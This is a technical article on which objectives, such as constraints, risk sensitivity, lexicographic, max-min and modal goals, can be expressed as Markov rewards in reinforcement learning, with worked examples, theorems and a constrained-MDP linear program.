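# Constrained, risk-sensitive and modal objectives beyond expected cumulative reward

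## Policies, expected cumulative reward and what it means to express an objective

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting step by step in a world that responds partly at random. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions, which is called the Markov property. MDPs are the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and feedback.

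The usual way to give such an agent an objective is to assign a numerical reward to each step and have the agent maximize the expected total. Many ordinary goals do not take this form, and four kinds of them matter here.

- A constrained objective asks for as much of one thing as possible while another stays within a limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the case of a government that must slow a virus while the economy stays productive.
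- A risk-sensitive objective looks at the bad end of the outcomes as well as at the average. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out, although the gamble is worth $100,000 more on average.
- A chance constraint caps the probability of a stated bad event. A traveller leaves for the airport at the latest hour that still keeps the chance of missing the flight under two per cent.
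- A modal objective concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. A driver in the desert keeps enough fuel to get back to the last petrol station and is quite happy never to see the place again.

### Rewards, policies and occupancy

A Markov reward is a single number for each step that depends only on the current state and action (and, in some definitions, the next state). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on the whole history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, though it may randomise. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

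One run through the process is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. This keeps the return finite even if the trajectory never ends, and gives earlier rewards more weight. The return can be random because both the environment and the policy can be random. The standard objective is the expected return.

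A delivery robot is either on its round or parked. On its round it can continue or park, and once parked it stays parked forever. Each step earns 1 if the robot continues and 1/2 if it parks or is already parked. The rewards and transitions, but not the robot, come from an example in Szepesvári's lecture notes, *The Fundamental Theorem*. With discount factor γ = 1/2, a robot that always continues collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and one that parks at once collects 1.

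The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Here an action counts 1 on the first step, 1/2 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. If the robot continues with probability p whenever it is on its round, it is still on its round after t steps with probability p^t, so "continue" has occupancy p + p²/2 + p³/4 + … = p/(1 − p/2). The other two entries follow in the same way.

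| Chance of continuing, p | Continue | Park | Wait while parked | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three occupancies in each row sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2. Some authors multiply the occupancies by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1 and can be read as probabilities. This scaling does not affect the conclusions below.

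### Two facts about expected return

The expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Multiply each occupancy by the reward for that state and action, add up, and the result is the expected return:

expected return = Σ (occupancy of s, a) × (reward for s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

This only regroups the sum, adding together the rewards from all visits to the same state and action instead of adding rewards in the order they arrive. In the row for p = 1/2, the sum is 2/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 4/3.

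Expected cumulative reward is linear in the occupancies, but not in the action probabilities. A robot with p = 1/2 has action probabilities halfway between those of the two deterministic policies, but it earns 4/3, not 3/2, because its occupancy is only a third of the way from the bottom row to the top row. All the occupancy measures in this example lie on a straight line between those two rows, so for any Markov reward, the expected total rises at a constant rate, falls at a constant rate or stays the same along that line.

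Allowing policies to depend on history adds no new occupancy measures. Suppose the robot tosses a coin on the first step and then either continues forever or parks at once. This policy must remember the toss, but its occupancy is the average of the top and bottom rows, (1, 1/2, 1/2), which is also the occupancy of the stationary policy with p = 2/3. The lecture notes show that, in a finite MDP, any policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure from a given starting distribution. The stationary policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the occupancy of that state-action pair divided by the total occupancy of the state. Since the two policies have the same occupancy measure, they have the same expected return under every Markov reward.

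The second fact is that some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, again with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Write v\*(s) for the best expected return that any policy can get from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

v\*(s) = the maximum over actions a of [reward for s, a + γ × expected v\* of the next state].

A policy that picks a maximising action in every state achieves v\* from every starting point. At least one such action always exists, so an optimal policy need not randomise. It can randomise only among actions that tie for the maximum, at least in the states it reaches. If the robot receives a reward of c for each step it continues, it should continue when c is above 1/2 and park when c is below 1/2. A mixed policy is optimal only when c is exactly 1/2, where every value of p earns 1.

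### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed in 2004 that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be well understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is reward. The quotation is taken from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which sets out to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. The idea is influential but has critics within the field, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it as one of the dogmas.

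Szepesvári reads the hypothesis in two ways. It may be advice to concentrate research on problems with a single objective because that will advance the field fastest. Or it may be the claim that one reward function suffices for any problem an intelligent agent should solve. Theorems can help assess this claim, and constraints, risk and ability are good test cases because each seems to need something that an expected sum of rewards leaves out.

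In the robot example, suppose that continuing wears the battery, and the owner wants the highest expected return subject to an expected discounted number of "continue" steps of at most 1. Always continuing exceeds this limit, while parking at once satisfies it and gives a return of 1. The best stationary policy is p = 2/3, which reaches the limit exactly and gives a return of 3/2. No Markov reward can make this policy the only optimal one, because p = 2/3 lies strictly between the two deterministic policies. It can be optimal only if they tie, and then every other value of p is optimal too.

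Expected return can also miss differences in risk. The coin-tossing robot and the robot with p = 2/3 have the same occupancy measure, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected return. Yet under the original rewards, the coin-tosser gets a return of 1 with probability 1/2. The other robot gets a return of 1 only if it parks on the first step, which happens with probability 1/3, and otherwise gets at least 3/2. An owner who wants to avoid the low return, or wants its probability to be at most 40 per cent, has a clear reason to prefer the second robot but cannot express that preference as an expected sum of rewards over these two states.

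The problem is even clearer for objectives about ability. The transition function determines whether a parked robot *could* rejoin its round, but a Markov reward assigns numbers to states and actions without reference to that function. A designer who knows the transition function can choose the numbers accordingly, but whether this counts as expressing the objective depends on what "express" means.

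### Three meanings of "a reward expresses an objective"

A reward function can express an objective by making the desired policy optimal. This is easy for a deterministic stationary policy. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The desired policy then has return 0, which no policy can beat, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches does worse.

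Skalse and Abate use the same 0/−1 reward to describe which sets of policies can be the set of optimal policies for a Markov reward. They are exactly the sets formed by choosing a non-empty list of permitted actions for each state and including every policy that keeps to the lists. So no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because permitting all three actions permits every mixture of them. Nor can a Markov reward make the optimal policies exactly those that "always walk in the same direction", with the direction left open, because permitting all four directions in each square of a grid also permits zigzagging.

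Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, judge policies by their expected return from the start state. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state always have the same expected return, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other unacceptable. A designer who wants that distinction seems to lose nothing, since the two policies behave identically.

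A more serious objection is that anyone who can write down the 0/−1 reward already has the policy, and so has little need for an agent to find it. Bowling and colleagues raise a similar objection to behavioural definitions of goals, arguing that such definitions leave the agent little to compute beyond carrying out the policy that defines the goal.

**The reward reproduces the whole policy order.** An objective usually ranks all policies, and this ranking is its policy order. In this stronger sense, a reward expresses the objective only if one policy has a higher expected return than another exactly when the objective ranks it higher. Bowling and colleagues interpret "well thought of" in Sutton's sentence this way, and state axioms that a preference must satisfy for such a reward to exist.

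Skalse and Abate choose the policy order because learning rarely reaches the optimum in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem. It usually produces a suboptimal policy, and the reward influences which one. A reward that ranks only the best policies correctly can therefore misrank all the policies that learning produces in practice.

Abel and colleagues consider a small textbook grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, both of which end the run. Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach the goal quickly but, if it fails, would much rather it stood at the start forever than walked into the fire. Under the 0/−1 reward, an agent that stands still takes a wrong action on every step, so it receives −1 forever. An agent that walks into the fire receives −1 for only a few steps before the run ends. The reward therefore ranks walking into the fire above standing still, even though it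 has the right optimal policy.

The argument matters less when the model is small and known, because a solver can return the exact optimum and the ranking below it is never used. The argument also depends on which policies are ranked. Abel and colleagues rank only deterministic policies, while Skalse and Abate include randomised ones, which is a harder test. In the battery example, the only deterministic policies are parking and continuing, and the owner prefers parking because continuing breaks the limit. A reward that favours parking ranks these two correctly but fails once mixed policies are included, because it ranks parking above the mixed policy with p = 2/3, and the owner does not.

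In the strictest sense, a reward expresses an objective only if that same reward orders policies correctly under every transition function. This matters because a designer often has to write the reward before knowing how the world will respond, or trains the agent in a slightly inaccurate simulator. Skalse and Abate consider objectives given by rewards that may depend on the transition function. They call an ordinary reward contingently equivalent to such an objective if it yields the same policy order in one given environment, and robustly equivalent if it does so in all environments. Abel and colleagues prove that, even for some ordinary tasks, there are sets of environments with the same states and actions where each environment has a reward that works but no single reward works in all of them.

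Suppose that a parked robot gets back to its round with probability q on each step. The owner's modal objective imposes a penalty of 1 for every step the robot spends in a state from which it can no longer get back. If q is 0, a parked robot can never get back, and a reward of −1 for each parked step expresses the objective. If q is positive, however small, the robot can always get back, so it never incurs a penalty and the owner is indifferent between continuing and parking. No single reward works for all q, because it would have to give continuing and parking equal expected returns for every positive q. Expected return varies continuously with the transition probabilities, so the two would also be equal at q = 0, where the owner prefers continuing.

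A claim that reward suffices, or that it fails, therefore means little unless it specifies which of the three it concerns. The robot's owner can write a correct reward for the ability to return once q is known, but no single reward is correct for all q. A constrained objective whose best policy is deterministic passes the first test with the 0/−1 reward. Outside a few degenerate cases, it still fails the second, by a theorem of Skalse and Abate on when several rewards can be reduced to one.

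## Testing whether an objective can be written as a Markov reward

Before trying to write a reward for an objective, a designer can run a test that includes that theorem of Skalse and Abate. The designer checks whether the objective is linear in the occupancy measure, whether it depends on more of the return's distribution than the average, and whether it depends on what the agent could have done. An objective passes only if some Markov reward reproduces its whole ordering of policies under a fixed discount factor.

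### Is the objective linear in the occupancy measure?

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a Markov reward can only rank policies as some linear function of occupancy would. The objective itself can be nonlinear. For example, the cube of expected return ranks policies in the same order as expected return. An objective cannot be written as a Markov reward when no linear function gives the same ranking, and the quickest way to detect this is to compare policies with their mixtures. Suppose a relief agency has one lorry-load of food, which it sends to the eastern village with probability p and to the western village otherwise. The villages' expected shares are p and 1 − p, and the agency ranks policies by the smaller expected share. Always sending the lorry to the same village scores 0, whichever village it is, while tossing a fair coin scores 1/2. The occupancy measure of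 the coin toss is halfway between those of the two deterministic policies, so any Markov reward gives it the average of their values and cannot rank it above both.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Take k reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ in the same MDP with the same discount factor, and call their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. The objective may combine these by any rule at all, provided that its ranking of two policies depends only on their J-values. Theorem 1 says that if any Markov reward expresses the objective, then so does a weighted sum

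R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ

for some fixed weights, which may be negative. The converse is immediate, because a weighted sum of expected returns is the expected return of the weighted sum of rewards. The theorem is strong because it covers every Markov reward, including those that look nothing like R₁, …, Rₖ. A designer who has shown that no weighting works can stop looking.

The proof goes as follows.

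1. Suppose a reward R expresses the objective. Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ tie under the objective, so they have the same expected return under R.
2. This extends from the occupancy measures to the whole flat space around them, meaning the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that contains them all. Take two points in that space where J₁, …, Jₖ agree. Start at some occupancy measure x and move a small way towards each point, by the same fraction of the distance. If both moves end at occupancy measures, step 1 applies there, and linearity scales the result back up to the original two points.
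3. By linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those k functions, apart from an added constant that does not affect the ranking.

Step 2 requires that one can move a little in every direction from x and stay within the set of occupancy measures. Skalse and Abate derive this from a lemma that the set is open in the flat space. The lemma is wrong as stated, because the set is a closed polytope, a solid with flat faces that includes its boundary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also describes it as a polytope. In the delivery robot example, the set is a line segment, and from the end where the robot always continues, one can move in only one direction.

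The theorem still holds, because the proof needs only one interior point x, and any interior point will do. The robot that continues with probability 2/3 gives such a point. Skalse and Abate cite the lemma from their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That paper makes a narrower claim, which is enough for the proof, that the policies giving every action a positive probability map to an open set. Even without that result, such a point exists, because any non-empty convex set in finitely many dimensions has an interior point relative to the flat space it spans.

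Skalse and Abate compare Theorem 1 to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. In the MDP version, the k rewards correspond to the members' utility functions and R corresponds to the group's. Harsanyi's theorem does not directly apply to MDPs because it assumes finitely many outcomes and compares all lotteries over them, whereas an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the distributions over them.

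Four kinds of objective fail the test as a result.

**Lexicographic objectives** rank policies by J₁ and use J₂ only to break ties, as when safety comes first and speed second. A weighted sum can't reproduce this order unless every other reward ranks policies exactly like the first, exactly opposite to it, or not at all. With no weight on speed, the sum leaves ties unbroken. With any positive weight, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety, and randomised policies can make that loss arbitrarily small. Among deterministic policies, a lexicographic order always has a Markov reward. There are only finitely many such policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in safety, and a heavy enough weight on safety reproduces the order. To choose that weight, the designer has to know roughly how small the difference is.

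**Max-min objectives** rank policies by the lowest of their expected returns under several rewards, as the relief agency does. A single Markov reward can express such an objective in more cases than the one Skalse and Abate's corollary allows, where the same reward gives the lowest return under every policy. For example, if J₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and J₂ = 2J₁ − 1/2, each is the lower one for some policies, but their minimum always rises with J₁, so R₁ expresses the objective. Stationary policies are enough for max-min objectives, although Skalse and Abate suggest that the best policy may have to depend on which rewards have already been collected. Their definition uses expected returns, and for any policy, some stationary policy has the same expected returns. Memory would matter if the agency cared about the smaller share in each run.

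**Threshold objectives** count how many of the expected returns reach a set level. The count takes only a few values, while an expected return that varies across policies takes every value between its lowest and highest. So no Markov reward can express the count unless the count is the same for every policy.

**Constrained objectives** rank every policy that meets the limit above every policy that misses it. In Skalse and Abate's version, J₁ has to reach a level c. The objective ranks policies that reach c by J₂, and the others by how close J₁ comes to c. A Markov reward exists if no policy reaches c, if all of them do, or if J₁ and J₂ rank policies identically.

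These results assume that the rewards share a discount factor. Skalse and Abate report a result of Pitis, Bailey and Ba that even a sum of rewards can require a non-stationary policy if each reward has its own discount factor.

### Does the objective depend on the distribution of the return?

Suppose a run has two rewards and no discounting. A fair coin decides whether the run starts in a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. Both lead to the same third state, where the agent chooses a second reward of 1 or 0. Three possible policies are to choose 1 only if the first reward was 0, to decide by tossing an independent fair coin, and to choose 1 only if the first reward was 1.

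| Policy | Return | Variance | Probability of at least 1 | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the coin | Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent 50–50 | 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Same as the coin | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column gives the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst half of outcomes. For the independent policy, that half consists of the quarter of runs that return 0 and another quarter that return 1, so the average is 0.5.

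All three policies take the second payment half the time, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected return under every Markov reward. The occupancy measure records how often the agent takes the payment, but not whether it does so in runs that began well or badly. Yet the first policy does best on all three measures in the table.

Bowling and colleagues use the same set-up to show that a penalty on variance can make every optimal policy depend on the past. Suppose the objective is the mean return minus three times the variance of the return. Doing the opposite of the coin scores 1. The best stationary policy always takes the payment and scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A Markov reward always has an optimal stationary policy, so it cannot make doing the opposite of the coin the only optimal policy.

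In the coin problem, ranking only stationary policies lets a Markov reward express two of the three measures, but not variance. Stationary policies that behave differently always have different occupancy measures, because the occupancies determine the action probabilities in every state the agent reaches. If the agent takes the payment with probability p regardless of the coin, the probability of a return of at least 1 is (1 + p)/2 and the CVaR at 0.5 is p. Both increase linearly with p, so a reward for taking the payment ranks these policies correctly. Variance is 0.25 when p is 0 or 1 and 0.5 when p is 1/2. No Markov reward can produce that ranking, because expected reward is linear in p and cannot be higher at 1/2 than at both ends.

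The other two measures also fail once the agent can choose whether to take the first payment too. Taking only the first payment and taking only the second both guarantee a return of 1, so all three measures treat these policies as equal. A Markov reward that values them equally must give the same value to the stationary policy that takes each payment with probability 1/2, because its occupancy measure is halfway between theirs. But that policy has the return distribution in the middle row of the table, which is worse on all three measures. Among stationary policies, dependence on the return distribution therefore appears as non-linearity in the occupancy measure, which the mixture check from the relief agency example detects. Skalse and Abate prove a related obstacle for risk-averse utilities. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a return that is a curved, increasing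 function of another Markov reward's return across all conceivable trajectories.

### Does the objective depend on what was possible?

An owner who wants a parked robot to stay able to rejoin its round has a modal objective. A designer can test for this by keeping the policy fixed, changing the consequences of an action the policy never takes, such as pressing a restart button, and checking whether this changes the policy's evaluation under the objective. If it does, the designer may need to rewrite the reward whenever the transitions change, although Skalse and Abate prove that every modal reward has an ordinary equivalent in any one known environment.

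The form of the reward also matters when there is more than one environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that letting a reward depend on the next state arguably adds nothing in a fixed environment, because the designer can replace each such reward with its average over the possible next states. That average changes with the transition function, so the replacement does not carry over to other environments.

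The proof by Abel and colleagues that one reward may not serve several environments assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Their task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the task amounts to reaching state 1 and staying there. In the second, the actions swap effects, so the task amounts to reaching state 2 and staying there. A state-only reward would have to favour state 1 in one environment and state 2 in the other. But the 0/−1 reward, which also depends on the action, works in both. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on both state and action.

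### Finding the reward with a linear program

In a single known environment, a computer can decide whether a reward exists. Abel and colleagues consider three ways in which a designer might state a task:

- as a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the same expected return and beat every other policy;
- as an order over policies, which need not rank every pair;
- as an order over trajectories of a fixed length, for example one that puts reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above reaching a halfway point within twenty.

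For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues find cases that no Markov reward expresses.

The problem with two optional payments already contains one of their counterexamples. Suppose the task is to take exactly one payment. The acceptable policies are "take, then leave" and "leave, then take", while "take both" and "leave both" are unacceptable. Write V for the expected return under some Markov reward. Then

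V(take, leave) + V(leave, take) = V(take, take) + V(leave, leave),

because each side contains each of the four state–action pairs exactly once. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues compare the task to the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both", and argue that no other choice of transition function or discount factor would help.

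If "leave both" is the only unacceptable policy, a reward for each payment taken gives the three acceptable policies higher returns than the fourth. But if those three must also have equal returns, no Markov reward works, because the equation implies that the fourth has the same return too.

Several Markov rewards together can express an objective that a single one cannot. In the XOR task, the designer can require the expected number of payments to be at least 1 and at most 1. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both limits. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterises it in this way. The characterisation covers only deterministic policies. In the XOR task, a randomised policy that takes each payment with probability 1/2 also meets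 both limits.

Abel and colleagues use a linear program to find a single reward or show that none exists. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. For a set of acceptable policies, the method works as follows.

1. List the acceptable policies and their unacceptable neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
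2. Compute the occupancy measure of every policy on the list.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same expected return, and every neighbour's expected return to be lower by at least ε.
4. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

The rewards need an upper and a lower limit, since doubling them all would double ε. In the XOR task, the neighbours are "take both" and "leave both". Each must have a value at least ε below that of each acceptable policy, so their total must be at least 2ε below the total for the two acceptable policies. But by the equation above, the two totals are equal, so ε cannot be positive.

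Checking only the neighbours is enough because any policy in an MDP can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without ever lowering the expected return. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a path of such changes from an acceptable policy would have to leave the acceptable set through a neighbour. That step would lower the return, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A path to it from any unacceptable policy must then pass through a neighbour just before entering the acceptable set. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

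The other two kinds of task are simpler and need one linear constraint for each comparison the designer lists. To find one reward for several environments, the designer puts the constraints from all of them into the same program.

Abel and colleagues prove that the method runs in time polynomial in the length of the designer's list, but that list can be very long. With 20 states and 4 actions there are about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies, too many to rank in practice. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, even deciding whether any reward fits a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

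Abel and colleagues also ran the program on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. For each setting, they sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies and counted how many had a reward. In nearly every setting, some did not. The share with a reward fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike, and it was higher when the acceptable policies did not need equal returns. They warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often a real designer would choose a set with no reward, because people do not pick acceptable policies at random.

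In a second experiment, the agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, on the grid with a goal and a fire. It now slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. The two acceptable policies were both extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire moves at right angles to the direction it needs to go and relies on slips to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the reward from the linear program, but settled on slightly different policies with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The fast learning is not very surprising, since the program computes its reward from the acceptable policies, but it does show that an agent can learn from such a reward. Abel and colleagues do not claim that the cautious policies are better.

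Other ways of stating objectives have gaps too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards and linear temporal logic can each induce a policy order that the other cannot. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal".

### Which axiom does each objective break?

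*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats reward as a notation for preferences over behaviour. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward can represent preferences over probability distributions on finite histories (sequences of observations and actions) if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

- **Completeness.** For any two distributions A and B, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
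- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third distribution C, in the same proportions, does not change which of them is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

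The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they hold exactly when the designer ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u on histories. This already gives a reward of sorts, since each step can earn the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes the dependence and gives

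u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is a Markov reward and γ(t) is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. "Strength of preference" does not require numbers. A beats B by as much as C beats D if an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C.

Bowling and colleagues build on two earlier sets of axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add to the first four axioms the requirement that the past should not affect the comparison of two futures. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier, which may exceed 1. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, uses seven axioms and also derives a discount factor that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1, provided that there is discounting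 in the long run. Pitis also shows that an MDP with a fixed discount factor can match the true utility of the optimal policy, but values and utilities may differ for other policies, so the MDP may rank policies incorrectly even when it gives the right optimum.

The table lists the conditions each objective violates. Bowling and colleagues discuss the constrained and variance cases, and the others are easy to check by hand.

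| Objective | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise one return while limiting another | Independence, continuity | Worked out below |
| Lexicographic | Continuity | Any chance of more safety, however small, beats any gain in speed |
| Max-min | Independence | East and west tie at 0, but mixing each equally with east gives 0 and 1/2 |
| Number of thresholds reached | Independence | With a threshold of 0.6, a return of 1 beats 0, but equal mixtures with 0 both fall short |
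| Variance penalty | Independence, temporal γ-indifference | Worked out below |
| CVaR at 0.5 | Independence | "Always 1" beats "0 or 2", but after equal mixing with 0 both have a CVaR of 0 |
| Probability of a return of at least 2 | Temporal γ-indifference | Returns of 0 and 1 are equally bad, unless a payment of 1 comes first |
| Exactly one of two payments | Temporal γ-indifference | Taking the second payment is good or bad depending on the first |
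| Staying able to do something | No axiom, but the preferences are not over histories alone | The same history can leave different options open in different environments |

For the constrained case, suppose the expected cost must not exceed 1. Plan A earns 1 at no cost, and plan B earns 3 at a cost of 2. The designer prefers A because B breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed equally with doing nothing, the mixture with A earns 0.5, and the mixture with B earns 1.5 at an expected cost of 1, which is within the limit. The preference reverses, so independence fails. Continuity fails too. Suppose plan D earns 3 at a cost of 1, so the designer prefers D to A and A to B. Continuity requires some mixture of D and B to be exactly as good as A, but any mixture that gives B any probability breaks the limit and ranks below A.

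A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that such preferences are irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the usual argument for independence, which is to imagine that the coin that decides the mixture has already landed but nobody has seen it. If it landed on the common alternative, the decision makes no difference, and if it did not, one should pick whichever plan is better by itself. On this argument, a designer who accepts the mixture with B is making a mistake, because they would want to switch to A on learning that the coin had landed on B. The argument is convincing if the limit must hold in whatever situation the designer ends up in. It is much weaker if the limit is an average over a fleet of robots with a shared budget, because idle robots free up resources for the others and the designer has no reason to switch.

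Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in their coin example to temporal γ-indifference and point out that adding information to the state can fix it. If the agent's state includes the result of the coin, then "do the opposite" is a deterministic stationary policy, and some Markov reward makes it optimal. But enlarging the state does not give the right policy order, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With the earlier penalty weight of 3, a certain return of 1 scores 1 and a certain return of 0 scores 0. Mixing each equally with a certain return of 0 changes the scores to −0.25 and 0, which reverses the preference. In the enlarged state, choosing by an independent coin toss still scores −0.5, below both "always take" at 0.75 and "always leave" at −0.25, although its occupancy measure is halfway between theirs.

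Ranking policies by the probability of an event, by contrast, satisfies the first four axioms, because that probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Whether the ranking satisfies the fifth axiom depends on the event. In the coin problem, a designer who may vary the discount factor can express the probability of a return of at least 1. Each payment earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0 after a payment and 1 otherwise, so only the first payment counts. The three policies then score 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which are their probabilities of reaching that return. This does not contradict the earlier result, which assumed a fixed discount factor. The method fails for a return of at least 2, because the agent would have to know whether it already has one payment. It also does not fully cover a chance constraint, because maximising a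 return while capping a probability breaks independence and continuity like any other constraint.

The completeness axiom poses a more basic problem. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object that the axioms rule out goals whose parts the designer cannot compare. They add that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, as shown by the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery choices in which many people violate that axiom. Bowling and colleagues answer a related worry about human irrationality by separating people's stated goals from how they pursue them. This helps when someone pursues a consistent goal badly, but not when a designer has thought about two outcomes and still has no view on which is better.

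## Writing a constrained problem and solving it exactly

Constrained objectives fail the test for a Markov reward, but they are among the easiest objectives to optimise. Keeping each limit as a separate constraint, instead of including it in the reward, makes the problem a linear program. If the transition function is known, a computer can solve that program exactly.

### From a requirement to a constrained MDP

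A constrained MDP has a main reward r₀, one or more costs c₁, …, cₙ, and a limit dᵢ for each cost. The task is to find a policy that maximises expected return under r₀ while keeping the expected discounted total of each cost cᵢ at or below dᵢ. Policies may randomise and use the whole history. A lower limit on a total can be written as an upper limit by reversing the signs of the cost and the limit, and an upper and a lower limit at the same value fix the total at that value. The standard text is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Szepesvári draws on in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

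The designer first has to decide which quantity to optimise and which to limit. This choice matters most when the task turns out harder than expected, because the limit must still be met, so the optimised quantity gets worse. In the DeepMind robotics work that Szepesvári describes, the researchers set a minimum success rate and minimised energy use. On a harder task, such a robot uses more energy to maintain its success rate. If the researchers had limited energy use instead, the robot would fail more often.

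The limit has to match the way the costs add up. Suppose a robot may block a corridor in at most one step out of twenty. With a cost of 1 for each blocked step, the limit on the discounted total is 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.99. But discounting weakens this limit over time. A robot that keeps the corridor clear for 500 steps and then blocks it forever has a discounted total of only about 0.66, well under the limit. A designer who cares as much about next year as about today needs a discount factor closer to 1, or a limit on the long-run average cost per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies the long-run average setting.

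A rule that the agent must never enter some state can be written as a cost of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, with a limit of 0 on the expected discounted total. The cost is never negative, so with any positive discount factor the total can meet this limit only if the agent has no chance of entering the state. Szepesvári suggests a discount factor of 0 for this cost, but that can't be right for a limit measured from the start of the run, because the total would count only the first step and the agent could enter the forbidden state on the second.

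All other limits apply to an average over runs, so a single run may exceed them. The average also covers all possible starting states, so the designer must specify how likely each one is. The best policy can depend on this starting distribution, as a two-state example below shows.

### The linear program

The unknowns are the occupancies x(s, a), one for each state and action. Write μ(s) for the probability that a run starts in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The program is:

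maximise Σ x(s, a) r₀(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s, where the second sum runs over all s′ and a′;
- Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every limit i;
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

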